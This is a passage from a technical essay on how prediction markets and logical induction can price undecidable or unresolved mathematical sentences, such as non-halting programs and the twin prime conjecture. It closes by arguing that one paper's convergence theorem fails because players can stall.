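Bets can also be designed for sentences that may never be resolved, which weakens the usual objection to them. A ticket that pays a dollar if a program never halts seems worthless, because the payment never falls due. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, avoid this by paying the dollar at once and requiring the holder to return it if the program halts. Someone who is 95 percent sure that the program runs forever could pay 95 cents for this ticket, receive the dollar at once, and accept a small risk of having to return it.

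Suppose someone buys this ticket and another that pays a dollar if the program halts. They receive a dollar now, and if the program halts, the second ticket covers the refund. The two prices should therefore add up to a dollar, even if the program's behaviour is unprovable. But if money earns interest, a refund due in a million years costs almost nothing today. Late halting then has little effect on the prices, just as with discounting.

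A supporter of the wider scope can also reply to Mennen's point about rates. Suppose the theorem-prover checks shorter proofs first and the market fixes each sentence's price once the prover settles it. If φ has a proof of s symbols, we can use s to calculate a day by which its price will be right, whether or not we know in advance that φ is resolvable. Knowing that φ is resolvable adds only an upper limit on s, and that limit may be as large as the one given by B.

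Mennen's scope does make it easier to assess a method of estimation. If all the sentences are resolvable, we will eventually know how many of those given a 30 percent chance were true. With programs that may run forever, we see only the ones that have halted so far. If 20 percent of the programs given a 30 percent chance of halting have halted, the estimate may be too high, or another 10 percent may need more time, and we might never learn which. For a method that people want to test and improve, this is a better reason for the restriction than the existence of a computable bound.

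### Where later work draws the line

Some later work uses a scope close to Mennen's under other names. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers statements that a predictor's exact probability for some claim lies in a given interval. Enough computation would show whether each statement is true, and the paper uses "computational uncertainty" for doubt due to limited computing resources.

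*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as a way to assign probabilities to arithmetical sentences in general. It also discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. FairBot searches within a budget, and "there is a proof within this budget" is a bounded sentence. But FairBot only runs the search and does not estimate the probability that a proof exists.

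Bets on open conjectures can also have deadlines. In an example from *Payment Channels with Proofs* (2025), Alice bets 50 units against Bob's 10 that Bob will not have a proof of a certain statement by a fixed time. The bet is sure to be settled, but its odds give the probability that Bob will have a proof by then, which here is 10/60, or one in six. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh remark that real prediction markets on such questions often measure whether someone will prove a sentence rather than whether it is true. They also observe that earlier examples of decisions that depend on logical questions used only bounded questions, because the reward had to arrive at a fixed time.

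Their own proposal instead uses a game to extend the market to more complex sentences. For the twin prime conjecture, a falsifier names a number, and a verifier must then name a pair of twin primes above it. The price of the conjecture is what traders will pay to play as the verifier. According to their main theorem, the price tends to 1 if the verifier has a computable strategy that beats every computable opponent, and to 0 if the falsifier has one.

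The theorem cannot be right as stated. The verifier can win on any true Π2 sentence by searching until a suitable number turns up, and the falsifier can win on any false one by naming a counterexample. If the theorem held, the market's computable prices would therefore converge on the truth of every Π2 sentence, which the argument with the star-printing program D shows is impossible.

The proof does not account for stalling. The rules let players pass while they work out a move, so a player with no winning move can pass forever, and the opponent never collects. A deadline for each move would prevent this, but a verifier who needed more time to find a pair of primes would then lose even if the twin prime conjecture were true.
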